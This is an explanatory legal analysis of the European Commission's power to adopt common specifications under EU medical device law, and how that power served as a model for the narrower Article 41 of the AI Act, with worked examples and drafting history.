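# Common specifications in EU medical device law as a precedent for Article 41 of the AI Act

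## What is a common specification, and what power does device law give the Commission?

In European Union law, a common specification is a set of technical requirements, adopted by the European Commission itself, that provides a way to comply with a law. The EU otherwise relies on standards written by private bodies for this purpose. The Commission first received the power to adopt common specifications in 1998, for a short list of diagnostic tests used mainly to check donated blood and organs. In 2017 the EU legislature extended it to medical devices in general. Article 41 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, contains a similar but narrower power. Medical device law is the obvious precedent because, according to the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on standardisation for medical devices* (2024), the Commission had not yet used the power under the other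 laws that contain it, which include those on machinery, batteries and fertilisers as well as the AI Act. The Group (MDCG) consists of representatives of the member states and is chaired by the Commission.

### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Since the 1980s the EU has regulated many products under the "New Approach", in which the legislature writes general requirements into law and private organisations work out the technical detail. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745*, known as the MDR, has applied to medical devices since May 2021. *Regulation (EU) 2017/746*, known as the IVDR, has applied since May 2022 to in vitro diagnostic devices, which test samples taken from the body, such as blood. Annex I of each law sets out the "general safety and performance requirements" that every device on the market has to meet.

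A maker could prove from first principles that a device meets requirements this broad, but that takes time and can lead to disputes with whoever checks the file. Following a harmonised standard is quicker. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards for devices at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, Article 8 of the MDR gives devices built to that standard a presumption of conformity. This means authorities must assume the devices meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

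The maker does not have to follow the standard and can use another one, or its own design, if it can show that the result satisfies the law. The EU courts confirmed this in the *Orona* judgment of September 2023. According to the Medical Device Coordination Group's summary of the ruling, accepting only the measures in a standard would exclude every alternative, however safe, and hold back innovation.

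EN ISO 15223-1, the standard for the symbols on device labels, shows the route from request to reference. It begins with a standardisation request. The Commission adopted the one for the MDR and IVDR, numbered M/575, on 14 April 2021, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it the following month or shortly before. Most device standards then take shape alongside an international text, here one from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The European version has the same substance but needs an extra part, called Annex Z, which matches each clause to the legal requirement it covers. Consultants working for the Commission check the draft at three stages: the first committee draft, the enquiry and the formal vote. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard and propose its reference to the Commission, which can publish it, publish it with restrictions or refuse. By July 2024 the Commission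 had published the reference to the 2021 edition under both laws. (This particular standard is an oddity in one respect. Where a cited standard on symbols exists, makers have to use it.)

In *James Elliott* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission publishes its reference, even though a private body wrote the standard. The Commission responded by making its procedure more formal, and since December 2018 it has published references through binding decisions.

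Few of the requested standards have had their references published. The European Commission's *Standardisation state of play* (2024), a presentation to the MDCG that October, counts 26 standards with published references under the MDR, against 277 on the request list, and 15 out of 49 under the IVDR. It calls the shortage one of the most significant problems in putting the two laws into practice. It blames the shortage partly on the Commission's own long procedures and partly on a lack of experts on CEN and CENELEC committees, and also mentions the effect of the court rulings. The 9% figure for the MDR overstates the technical gap, since the list includes existing standards that only need revision and a manufacturer may still use a standard without a published reference. But a manufacturer that does so gets no presumption of conformity and has to argue that its device meets the legal requirements.

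### The exception for blood tests

The common specification began with *Directive 98/79/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (1998), the first EU law on in vitro diagnostics, and not as an answer to this shortage. The directive's preamble endorses the usual system, in which private bodies write voluntary standards, but makes an exception for tests that protect the blood supply and organ donation. Public authorities in some member states already set specifications for these tests, and the legislature wanted one European set to replace the national ones.

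The preamble also explains why the legislature treated these tests differently. Most diagnostic devices pose no direct risk to patients, trained professionals use them, and a second method can often confirm the result. The legislature therefore let manufacturers certify most of them on their own. But it asked for an "optimum level of safety and reliability" from products used in blood transfusion and in preventing AIDS and certain types of hepatitis. If a screening test misses HIV in donated blood, the virus can pass to the patient who receives it.

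Some legislators had wider doubts. Alain Pompidou, who steered the bill through the European Parliament, thought the New Approach unsuited to unstable biological reagents, which Pompidou said could cause serious diagnostic errors in 35% of cases. This account comes from a summary of the debate on Parltrack, a database of the Parliament's work. Pompidou was asking for quality control before and after sale, so these doubts are better evidence of the mood of the time than of the exception's origin.

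Article 5 of the directive put the exception into law by having the Commission adopt "common technical specifications" for the devices on List A, the highest risk group, and where necessary for those on List B. As with a harmonised standard, member states had to presume that a device made to these specifications complied with the law. Unlike with a harmonised standard, manufacturers had to follow the specifications "as a general rule", and could depart from them only with good reasons and a solution "of a level at least equivalent". Article 5 did not require a harmonised standard to be missing before the Commission could adopt specifications.

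The specifications themselves followed four years later, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 May 2002 on common technical specifications* (2002). They covered tests for the main blood groups and for HIV, hepatitis B, C and D, and HTLV, another human retrovirus. They were far more detailed than general requirements. The maker of an HIV antibody screening test had to try it on 400 specimens positive for HIV-1, including 40 from outside subtype B, and 100 positive for HIV-2, and the test had to detect every true positive. The maker also had to run the test on 5,000 donations from at least two blood centres, including donations from first-time donors. Specificity, the share of uninfected samples that the test correctly clears, had to reach 99.5%, which allows at most 25 false positives in 5,000. Another 200 specimens had to come from hospital patients, and 100 from people whose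 blood might interfere with the test, such as pregnant women. Manufacturers and the authorities checking their files therefore knew exactly how accurate a test had to be. The European Commission amended the decision in 2009.

### Article 9 of the MDR

In 2017 the legislature expanded this exception for a few blood tests into a general power. The MDR defines common specifications as technical or clinical requirements, "other than a standard", that provide a means of complying with the law. The four paragraphs of Article 9 set out when the Commission may adopt them and what they do.

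Paragraph 1 gives three grounds, joined by "or", so any one of them is enough.

- No harmonised standards exist. Under Article 8 a "harmonised standard" in the MDR means one with a published reference, so a finished standard still waiting for its reference does not count. On the October 2024 figures this ground was probably available for much of the request list.
- The relevant harmonised standards "are not sufficient". Article 9 contains no test of sufficiency, which leaves the Commission wide room for judgement.
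- There is a need to address public health concerns. This ground works even where a perfectly good standard exists, and it is the closest to the thinking of 1998.

The paragraph does not require the Commission to first ask CEN or CENELEC for a standard, wait for a deadline to pass or show that they refused. It also says the Commission "may" act, so the Commission is not obliged to. These omissions also matter for a comparison with the AI Act. The main limit is subject matter. Specifications under Article 9 can deal with the requirements of Annex I, with technical documentation, and with clinical evidence before and after a device goes on sale. Quality management systems, which harmonised standards can cover, are not on the list.

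Before adopting common specifications, the Commission must consult the MDCG, though it does not need the group's agreement. The European Parliament and Council added in the preamble that the Commission should consult stakeholders and take account of European and international standards.

The second check, a vote by member states, has more force. A common specification is an implementing act, a binding Commission measure that sets uniform conditions for applying a law, and it must go through the examination procedure of Regulation (EU) No 182/2011. The Commission submits its draft to a committee of member-state representatives, who vote by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If a qualified majority votes in favour, the Commission adopts the act. If a qualified majority votes against, the Commission cannot adopt the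 draft, but may amend it or take it to an appeal committee. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can normally adopt the act. But where the act concerns human health or safety, as device specifications do, the Commission must first submit an amended draft to the committee or take the original to the appeal committee. If the appeal committee reaches no qualified majority either, the Commission may adopt the act. Governments therefore need a qualified majority against a specification to be sure of blocking it. The European Parliament has no veto. It can object only that the draft goes beyond the powers granted by the law, and the Commission must then review the draft.

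Under paragraph 2, a device that meets the specification is presumed to conform to the requirements that the specification covers. The same presumption applies to a device that meets a cited standard.

The two differ in paragraph 3. Manufacturers "shall comply" with common specifications unless they can duly justify a solution that is at least equivalent in safety and performance. The 1998 phrase "as a general rule" is gone, but the duty to justify remains. This fits a little awkwardly with the definition, which calls a specification "a means" of complying, because manufacturers who use other means must justify them and reach the level the specification sets. In practice, the European Commission softens the change with a transition period, during which manufacturers may use a new specification voluntarily.

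### Two cases where the Commission has to act

Paragraph 4 removes the option of an equivalent solution for the products listed in Annex XVI of the MDR, so their makers must follow the common specifications. These products have no intended medical purpose but resemble medical devices in how they work and in their risks. Examples include dermal fillers and coloured contact lenses that do not correct sight.

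Under Article 1(2), the MDR applies to each group of Annex XVI products only from the date on which the common specifications for that group apply. The legislature therefore ordered the Commission to adopt them, originally by 26 May 2020, and to cover at least risk management and, where necessary, clinical evaluation of safety. It gave no reason for ruling out equivalents. A plausible reason is that a purely cosmetic product has no medical benefit to weigh against its risks, so a manufacturer would have little basis for its own judgment of whether the risks are acceptable.

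The other mandate, in Article 17(5), concerns the reprocessing of single-use devices, which means cleaning and sterilising them for reuse. Where national law allows this, the reprocessor normally takes on all the duties of a manufacturer. Member states may relax those duties for hospitals if the reprocessing follows common specifications on matters such as validating the cleaning process, testing the result and tracing each device. The Commission's original deadline for adopting these specifications was also 26 May 2020. If it missed the date, hospitals were to follow harmonised standards and national rules instead. The standards are therefore a fallback for the specifications, which reverses the usual order.

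The IVDR has neither of these special cases. Its Article 9 has only three paragraphs, with the same grounds, consultation and voting, presumption, and duty to justify. It replaces clinical evaluation with performance evaluation, meaning evidence that a test detects what it should. The Medical Device Coordination Group describes the IVDR specifications as mainly a continuation of the old ones for high-risk tests.

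### One lens under three rules

Suppose a company makes a tinted contact lens that corrects short sight, and dye might leak from it into the eye. A harmonised standard with a published reference allows one microgram of dye a day (the figures here are invented). If the lens stays within that limit in the prescribed test, the company can rely on the presumption that the lens meets the requirement on leaking substances. If the lens releases two micrograms, the company can still sell it, but has to show by other evidence, perhaps toxicology studies, that it meets the general requirements of Annex I.

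If an ordinary common specification set the same limit, a lens under one microgram would be in the same position as before. For the two-microgram lens, evidence that two micrograms is safe enough would no longer be enough. The company would have to show that its lens is at least as safe as one that meets the limit, for instance because it uses a dye with less than half the toxicity. The difference may be smaller in practice, because notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess riskier devices before sale, must consider both harmonised standards and common specifications, even when the maker claims to follow neither. A company well outside a cited standard can therefore expect hard questions about it.

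If the company sells the lens only to change eye colour, the lens falls under Annex XVI. The limit in the specification for that group makes it unlawful to sell the two-microgram lens, however mild the dye. If the company markets one lens both to correct vision and to change eye colour, Article 1(3) requires the lens to meet both sets of rules, so the limit still applies.

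## How has the Commission used the power for medical devices?

By April 2026 the Commission had adopted three sets of common specifications under the MDR and IVDR. They cover the reprocessing of single-use devices, diagnostic tests in the highest risk class, and Annex XVI products, which resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose. The legislature had ordered the Commission to write the rules on reprocessing and on Annex XVI products. The Commission chose to write the rules on diagnostic tests without such an order, though it based them on the specifications of 2002. The Commission has not used Article 9 to clear the backlog of standards on its request list.

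### Reprocessing single-use devices

The Commission adopted Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/1207 on reprocessing single-use devices on 19 August 2020, under the mandate in Article 17(5) of the MDR. It has applied since 26 May 2021. A hospital that relies on it, or an outside firm working for the hospital, must first assess whether the device can withstand reprocessing, then validate each step from cleaning to sterilisation, set a maximum number of cycles and trace every device through them. The legislature had wanted the Commission's own rules from the start, so the regulation was not a response to a late standard.

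The practical effect seems to have been small. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise both device laws, cites a 2024 report on single-use devices. The report found that member states applied the rules unevenly, that the requirements were complex, and that the market for reprocessing was "very limited and unattractive". The specifications are at most part of the cause, because each member state decides whether to allow reprocessing.

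### Tests for HIV and other infections

Only the specifications for diagnostic tests rest on Article 9 alone. They apply to certain class D tests, where a wrong result puts the patient and the wider public at high risk. The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022) cites two of the three grounds in Article 9, stating that harmonised standards did not exist for some of the requirements and that the tests raised public health concerns.

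The new regulation continued an existing practice, as public authorities had been setting the rules for these tests for two decades. According to the preamble, the 2002 specifications "remain relevant" and the Commission updated them where necessary. The preamble mentions no standard that CEN or CENELEC had failed to deliver, even though the regulation appears to fill a gap in the standards.

The regulation has thirteen annexes. One contains general rules, one covers blood groups, and the other eleven each cover an infectious disease or the agent that causes it. Six of these were not in the original 2002 decision: variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, cytomegalovirus, Epstein-Barr virus, syphilis, Chagas disease and SARS-CoV-2.

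The Commission adopted the regulation on 4 July 2022, but manufacturers did not have to follow it until 25 July 2024. In the two years before that date, a test that met either the old or the new specifications had the presumption of conformity.

In August 2024 the Commission published a draft amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/... amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2024). According to the industry guide *EU MDR Common Specifications* (Chen, 2026), the draft would add hepatitis E, toxoplasmosis, malaria and four mosquito-borne viruses, including dengue and Zika. The Commission had not adopted the draft by April 2026.

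### An HIV test that falls short

The main figures for a laboratory HIV antibody test have not changed since 2002. The test must still detect all of at least 500 positive specimens and give a negative result for 99.5% of the blood donors tested. Under the 2022 annex, the positive specimens must include 25 serum samples no more than a day old and at least three specimens of each available HIV-1 subtype. The manufacturer must also run the test on 30 seroconversion panels, each a series of samples taken from a newly infected person as antibodies start to appear, and on 40 samples from the stage before antibody tests normally react. Throughout, it must compare the results directly with those of a state-of-the-art test already on the EU market, if there is one.

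Suppose a new test detects every positive specimen but wrongly flags 34 of 5,000 uninfected donors. The maker repeats the test on those 34, and 30 react again. Only repeated reactions count as false positives, so the specificity is 4,970 out of 5,000, or 99.4%. The limit is 25 false positives, so the test fails.

The maker can improve the test or try to justify not meeting the specification. It might argue that its test detects infections several days earlier, and that this protects patients more than five extra false alarms harm donors. Article 9 does not settle whether a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another, so the maker could not be sure that its notified body would accept this argument.

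A missed infection is harder to justify. If the test detects 399 of 400 HIV-1 specimens, the maker must first try to find out why. It can run the missed specimen on other tests, use a different method, check the patient's diagnosis or test later samples. These checks may show that the specimen was never positive. If it was positive, the test has failed, and it is difficult to think of a justification for a blood-screening test that misses HIV. A maker that could obtain only 80 of the required 100 HIV-2 specimens would have a better case, because it might supply the missing evidence in another form.

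A test that misses 0.75% of HIV-1 infections still has about a 5% chance of detecting all 400 specimens, so a perfect score leaves some doubt about a test's sensitivity.

The thresholds vary with the type of test. Rapid tests need only 1,000 donors and 99% specificity. For self-tests, the manufacturer must recruit members of the public, including 200 who know they have HIV and 400 who do not know their status. For tests that look for the virus's genetic material, almost every acceptance criterion is "according to the state of the art" rather than a figure. So the Commission left much to the judgement of manufacturers and notified bodies even in the most detailed specifications it has written.

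### Products with no medical purpose

The Commission adopted the third set, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346*, on 1 December 2022 under Articles 1(2) and 9(1) of the MDR. Its first annex sets out a common method of risk management. Six more annexes cover contact lenses, implants that alter the body, injectable fillers, equipment for removing fat, lasers and similar devices for the skin, and brain stimulators.

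The rules are mostly about process. For example, manufacturers of coloured contact lenses must analyse the risks of a badly shaped edge and of unsafe raw materials. The Commission aligned the annexes with the international standard ISO 14971 so that its method would fit the one medical device makers already use. In this respect, the Commission's specification depends on the work of a private standards body.

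The Commission has not written specifications for every Annex XVI product. It left out those that nobody appeared to be selling in the EU, such as contact lenses with a microchip. It also left out some items placed in or on the eye because it had too little information to write rules. Without specifications, these items presumably remain outside the MDR.

Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2347, a companion act of the same day, is not a common specification, although some lists, including Chen's, count it as one. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2023) shows that the regulation's legal basis is Article 51 and that it moves certain products, such as liposuction equipment, into higher risk classes so that a notified body has to assess them.

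### How long did it take?

The MDR and IVDR date from April 2017. When the legislature postponed the MDR by a year because of COVID-19, it also moved the two deadlines for common specifications from 26 May 2020 to 26 May 2021.

| Specifications | Legal basis | Deadline for adoption | Adopted | Applied from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing (2020/1207) | MDR, Article 17(5) | 26 May 2021 | 19 August 2020 | 26 May 2021 |
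| Class D tests (2022/1107) | IVDR, Article 9(1) | none | 4 July 2022 | 25 July 2024 |
| Annex XVI products (2022/2346) | MDR, Articles 1(2) and 9(1) | 26 May 2021 | 1 December 2022 | 22 June 2023 |

The Commission met the revised deadline for reprocessing, but it issued the Annex XVI specifications 18 months after the revised deadline and 30 months after the original one. By then the law firm Osborne Clarke (2022) was calling them "eagerly awaited". The Commission did not explain the delay in the regulation, but the preamble suggests that the task was difficult, because the Commission needed one method for products as different as fillers and brain stimulators and lacked basic information about some of them. It may also have felt less pressure after the pandemic delayed the MDR as a whole.

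The delay mattered because the MDR did not cover these products until the specifications applied. Medtech Insight's *Commission Publishes Draft Implementing Regulation For Insufficiently Regulated Products* describes many aesthetic devices as unregulated, or regulated only partly and only in some member states.

Manufacturers also needed time to comply. A company cannot usually show that a cosmetic product is equivalent to a medical device, so it often has to run its own clinical investigation, and most companies also need a notified body's approval. The Commission thought companies could do neither in the six months before the rules applied. It therefore let them keep selling products already lawfully on the market, provided they made no significant changes. Products needing a clinical investigation had until June 2028, and others needing a notified body had until June 2025. Companies also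 had to take intermediate steps, such as signing an agreement with a notified body.

The Commission extended these dates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/1194* (2023), adopted two days before the specifications applied, to match the longer periods that the legislature had just granted to medical devices. The final dates are now the end of 2029 for products that need an investigation and the end of 2028 for the others. Some fillers may therefore stay on sale without a full assessment for more than twelve years after the legislature decided to regulate them. The Commission then issued a seven-page set of questions and answers on the new timetable, which was complicated enough to confuse the companies concerned, according to Medtech Insight's *Commission Text Clarifying Timelines For Annex XVI Devices May Leave Companies Dazed*.

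The record gives only limited support to Chen's description of common specifications as faster to adopt than harmonised standards. The last stage can be quick. Public feedback on the class D draft closed on 9 March 2022, according to Bristows' *European Commission consults on draft common specifications* (2022), and the Commission adopted the regulation less than four months later. But the IVDR was already five years old, and the Commission had the 2002 text to start from. The 2024 amendment had an even closer model, yet the Commission had still not adopted it 20 months after publishing the draft. When the Commission writes the rules itself, it does not have to wait for CEN and CENELEC, but it still has to find the experts and the data.

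### Does the Commission have too much discretion?

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy on medical device regulation, argues that Article 9 gives the Commission "almost full discretion" to tighten the requirements for devices. The Commission can put pressure on the standards bodies, or bypass them if they do not comply, while the MDCG and the expert panels have a right to be heard but no power to decide. The institute doubts that anyone at the Commission has ever developed a device and brought it to market, and fears that stricter rules will keep useful products from patients. It also thinks manufacturers cannot in practice meet the duty to justify departing from the specifications, which would make the specifications effectively binding.

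The institute's criticism is partly overstated. Parliament and the Council gave the Commission the power, whereas the institute says the Commission gave it to itself. The institute's account of who can limit the Commission also omits the committee of member states, which can block a draft by qualified majority. That committee gave a favourable opinion on both of the 2022 regulations, so governments representing most of the EU's population supported them. The Commission also put the class D draft out for public comment. Neither safeguard answers the complaint about expertise, because the committee consists of government representatives and the Commission can disregard public comments.

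A better reply is that the Commission has used the power narrowly. It has set specifications only for products that the legislature assigned to it and for tests that public authorities already regulated, and it left the main HIV thresholds unchanged. The public health case is strong in both areas, because a missed infection can harm a transfusion patient and the rules on fillers and implants used to be patchy. This record would not stop a future Commission from going further.

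The institute's argument about the duty to justify is stronger. The HIV example suggests that a manufacturer could hardly justify a missed infection, although it may have more freedom over the number or type of specimens.

MedTech Europe, the main trade association, has other priorities. The summary of its *MDR/IVDR Revision* (2026) criticises slow and unpredictable assessments, high costs and inconsistent interpretation, and does not mention common specifications. On AI, the association even wants the Commission to write more rules by a deadline. For notified bodies, the problem is more likely to be workload. The Department of Health and Social Care expected the Annex XVI rules to increase demand for their services, although it had heard of no substantive supply problems. MedTech Europe also cites a 2023 survey in which half of clinicians reported trouble obtaining devices since the MDR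 began, but the survey concerns the whole law, so it is weak evidence against the specifications.

### The proposal to widen Article 9

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the MDR and IVDR. The proposal would keep the three grounds in Article 9, the consultation of the MDCG and the vote by member states, but it would remove most of the limit on subject matter. At present the Commission can write specifications only on the topics that Article 9(1) lists. Under the proposal it could write them for any of "the requirements set out in this Regulation", and the list would only give examples.

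The new examples include manufacturers' reports and plans and notified bodies' procedures for assessing devices. The Commission could also adopt common specifications for quality management systems, which are not on the present list. Chen concludes that the proposal does not fundamentally change the framework. That is true of the procedure, but the list of topics is the main legal limit on the power today, and the Johner Institute's objection would be stronger without it.

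Manufacturers would still have to justify departing from a common specification, but this duty would fit some of the new topics badly. Manufacturers can show that a different test design is equally safe, but it is less clear how they would show that a different report format offers an equivalent "level of safety and performance".

The proposal would also replace Article 17. Devices would count as reusable unless the manufacturer justified a single-use label, and the Commission could still adopt specifications on reprocessing but would no longer have to. MedTech Europe strongly opposes presuming that devices are reusable, which it says departs from established safety principles.

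The revised law would also let the Commission amend the general safety and performance requirements in Annex I by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can veto. This goes further than a common specification, which only sets out how to meet those requirements. When the Commission writes specifications for devices that count as high-risk AI systems, it would have to take the AI Act's requirements for such systems into account. MedTech Europe would rather have the AI Act's requirements added to Annex I, through a delegated act within 12 months of the revised law taking effect.

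The proposal was before the European Parliament in March 2026 (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026), and in May MedTech Europe was still urging Parliament and the Council to amend it.

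## How did the device clause become Article 41, and what was changed?

The Commission's first draft of Article 41, from April 2021, closely followed Article 9 of the MDR. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, then replaced the draft's broad grounds for action with a list of conditions. Much of the new wording came from negotiations over a separate law on machinery. The final article gives a common specification nearly the same legal effect as in device law, but lets the Commission adopt one in far fewer situations.

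### The wording of 2021

Article 41 is in the part of the AI Act that covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. Providers, the Act's term for the companies that put these systems on the market, must meet requirements such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. The Commission proposed that it be allowed to write common specifications for these requirements if no harmonised standards existed, if it considered them "insufficient", or if there was "a need to address specific safety or fundamental right concerns".

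The MDR, as published on EUR-Lex, has the same three grounds in the same order, except that it uses "not sufficient" instead of "insufficient" and its last ground concerns public health. Both texts then provide that the Commission "may, by means of implementing acts, adopt common specifications", and end the paragraph with the same sentence on the examination procedure, apart from the article number. The later paragraphs on the presumption of conformity also match, as does the duty to "duly justify" solutions "at least equivalent thereto".

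The drafters made the Commission's own opinion the explicit test of whether standards were good enough, which Article 9 only implies. They replaced the duty to consult the MDCG with a looser duty to gather the views of expert groups set up under other product laws. They also left out the statement that manufacturers "shall comply" and included no counterpart to the strict rule for Annex XVI products.

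The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) traces the proposal to President von der Leyen's political guidelines, the 2020 White Paper on AI and requests from Parliament and national leaders. It does not name device law among them, so the case that Article 9 was the model rests on the wording.

That case is fairly strong, but the Commission's lawyers may simply have been using stock phrases. The laws on fertilisers, batteries and machinery also provide for common specifications, and the Commission proposed the machinery law on the same day as the AI Act. Stock phrasing would explain the sentence on the examination procedure, which is standard in EU legislation. It is a weaker explanation for the three matching grounds in the same order, or for the duty to justify, which goes back to the 1998 directive on diagnostic tests. Device law is the most likely source,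 perhaps through another draft. The wording is not enough to identify which device law the drafters used, because the European Parliament and Council put almost the same clause into the IVDR.

### How the legislature narrowed the power

According to a note from the Council of the EU (2022), the governments rewrote the article in 2022 to "limit the Commission's discretion", using wording from a Commission non-paper, an informal document for discussion. The Commission had issued that non-paper during the negotiations on the Machinery Regulation to set out a common approach for product laws in general, according to a later note from the Council of the EU (2022). Machinery law is a much less likely source of the 2021 draft than medical device law, but the machinery negotiations clearly shaped the final text.

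A negotiating table from July 2023 sets the positions of the European Commission, Parliament and Council beside a draft agreement. The Council had deleted all three original grounds. Under its version, the Commission could adopt common specifications only if it had requested a standard, the standards bodies had refused or missed the deadline, and the Official Journal contained no reference to a suitable standard. The Council also added a right for member states to challenge a specification.

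The Council also wanted to delete the duty to justify. Providers could then have ignored a common specification as freely as they can ignore a harmonised standard. Parliament kept the duty, and it remained in the draft agreement.

Parliament's amendments of June 2023, also on EUR-Lex, took the same general approach as the Council but allowed more exceptions. The Commission could act if a standard failed to satisfy the law or the request, or after a refusal or "undue delays". A published reference to a standard would normally rule out a specification, unless the standard "must be revised". Parliament also wanted the Commission to explain why it was using common specifications and to consult the standards bodies throughout the drafting. It would have ordered the Commission to write one specification, on how providers should report the energy and resources that high-risk systems consume, similar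 to the MDR's orders on reprocessing and Annex XVI products. Of these additions, the final article includes only the ground that a standard does not comply with the request.

### The final article

Before it can adopt a common specification, the Commission must have asked at least one of the European standardisation organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) for a harmonised standard. The request must then have failed in one of four ways:

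- none of the organisations accepted it;
- they did not deliver the standard by the deadline in the request;
- the standard "insufficiently" addresses fundamental rights concerns;
- the standard does not comply with the request.

In every case, the Official Journal must also contain no reference to a harmonised standard covering the requirements, and the Commission must not expect to publish such a reference "within a reasonable period". The Act does not define that term.

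If the conditions are met, the Commission informs the member states' standardisation committee and consults the advisory forum while drafting. The forum represents industry, civil society and researchers, and the standards organisations are permanent members, so they can comment on a text that replaces their own work. The Council had wanted the Commission to consult the AI Board instead. The Board consists of member-state representatives and is the closest equivalent to the MDCG. Governments still vote on the draft under the examination procedure.

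A specification is also temporary. Once the Commission publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, it must repeal the parts of the specification that cover the same requirements. If a member state thinks a specification does not fully meet the Act's requirements, it can send the Commission a detailed explanation. The Commission must assess the explanation, but it amends the specification only "if appropriate".

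| | MDR, Article 9 | AI Act proposal, 2021 | AI Act, final Article 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | No standard, insufficient standards, or public health concerns | No standard, insufficient standards, or safety or fundamental rights concerns | A failed request, and no reference in the Official Journal or expected soon |
| Consultation | MDCG | Expert groups under other product laws | Advisory forum |
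| Vote by member states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subject matter | Safety and performance, technical documentation, clinical evidence | Requirements for high-risk AI | Requirements for high-risk AI and duties for general-purpose models |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Departure from the specification | Allowed with an equivalent solution, except for Annex XVI products | Allowed with an equivalent solution | Allowed with an equivalent solution |
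| Repeal once a standard has a reference | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Member states' right to object | None in the article | None in the article | Yes, but no veto |

Recital 121 of the Act gives the reasons for these limits. It first gives standardisation a key role in providing technical solutions and in promoting "competitiveness and growth in the single market" (as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). It then calls the common specification an "exceptional fall back solution". Before considering a specification, the Commission should take into account whether a standard is late because the subject is technically complex. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but a court would probably use them to interpret the vague phrase "within a reasonable period". Article 9 of the MDR does not make common specifications exceptional.

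Providers may depart from an Article 41 specification, but they must then justify their alternative, as the summary in the European Commission's *Article 41*, a page of its help desk for the Act, correctly states. As in device law, this duty makes a specification stricter than a harmonised standard, but the test for the alternative differs. The MDR compares the two solutions by safety and performance, while under Article 41 the provider's own solution must meet the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent". A test of safety and performance alone would not have suited the AI Act, since an AI system may also have to meet requirements on record-keeping or human oversight, where equivalence is harder to measure.

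### General-purpose AI models

The 2021 proposal covered only high-risk systems. The Council extended the article to general-purpose AI systems, and Parliament extended it to "foundation models". The final text uses the term general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. A specification could, for instance, set out how a developer should document such a model or test one powerful enough to pose a systemic risk. The Commission would first have to request a standard for these duties too.

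Developers of these models can already rely on codes of practice, which industry and other experts help to draft. A common specification would grant a presumption of conformity, which a code does not, as the preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) points out. Device law has no equivalent to such a specification, because the Commission writes device specifications for finished products, not for a component that may end up in thousands of them.

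### Three cases under both laws

Suppose no standard exists for testing recruitment software for bias, and nobody has requested one. However urgent the problem, the Commission cannot write a specification under Article 41 until it has requested a standard and either every organisation it asked has refused or the deadline has passed. If device law had a similar gap, the Commission could consult the MDCG and put a draft to the member states straight away.

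The result is less clear if the standards organisations have accepted a request but are late. In device law the delay does not matter, because the Commission can act whenever no reference has been published, even before the deadline. Under the AI Act, a missed deadline satisfies the condition that the request has failed, but the Commission must also expect that no reference will be published within a reasonable period. It can probably act if CEN and CENELEC are two years from finishing, but it probably has to wait if they promise the standard in three months. Several such promises in a row could prevent it from acting for a long time.

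The Commission may also cause the delay. Suppose CEN delivers a sound standard on time, and the Commission then takes a year to check it and publish the reference. Providers have no presumption of conformity in the meantime, but none of the four failures has occurred, so Article 41 does not help them. Article 9 of the MDR would let the Commission issue a specification even if it had caused the gap itself. This difference matters because the Commission's own procedures have already held up device standards.

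The two laws differ most when a standard's reference has already been published and the standard then proves inadequate. Suppose the bias test in such an AI standard misses discrimination against older applicants. If a device standard had a comparable weakness, the Commission could leave it in place and adopt a stricter specification beside it, relying on public health or on the ground that the standards "are not sufficient". Under Article 41, a failure to address fundamental rights is one of the four listed failures, but the Commission could not adopt a specification because the standard's reference has been published. The Commission's summary of Article 41 omits this condition on references, which makes the power look closer to the one in device law than it is.

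The ground on fundamental rights still has a use under this reading, because the AI Act uses the term "harmonised standard" differently from the MDR. According to the annotations in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 41*, the term in the AI Act means a European standard adopted at the Commission's request, whether or not the Commission has published its reference. The Commission can therefore receive a finished standard, find that it neglects fundamental rights, refuse to publish the reference and write a specification instead.

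The rest of the article supports the strict reading. A specification has to give way as soon as a standard gets its reference, so it would be odd if the Commission could adopt one to compete with a standard that already has a reference. The drafting history also supports this reading. Parliament's exception for standards that "must be revised" would have covered the faulty bias test, but the legislature dropped it. The draft agreement of July 2023 also seems to have joined a missing reference and some defect in the standards with "or", whereas the final text joins the conditions with "and".

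Still, the Commission has two ways to reach the same result. It can argue that the standard does not cover the requirement at all, since a published reference blocks a specification only for the requirements that the standard covers. This argument might work if the standard did not address age at all, but it would hardly work if the standard included a poor test for age discrimination. The Commission can also withdraw the reference after an objection from a member state or Parliament, under Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the general law on European standards. Withdrawal would remove the presumption of conformity from every provider using the standard, and the Commission would still need grounds to believe that no corrected version was coming. The AI Act therefore requires the Commission to take one of these steps before it can adopt a common specification in response to an inadequate standard,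 while device law lets it adopt one directly.

The AI Act also drops safety from the original ground on "safety or fundamental right concerns", leaving only fundamental rights. If a delivered standard is weak on safety, the Commission has to show that it does not comply with the request, which would be easy enough if the request were carefully written.

### AI in medical devices

The two powers can apply to the same product. One example is software that marks suspected tumours on scans and needs a notified body's approval under the MDR. The MDR and IVDR are among the product laws in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act, so the software is also a high-risk AI system and has to meet the AI Act's requirements directly, from August 2028. The Commission could use Article 9 of the MDR to specify what clinical evidence the maker needs, and Article 41 of the AI Act to specify how the maker should check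 whether the training scans represent all groups of patients.

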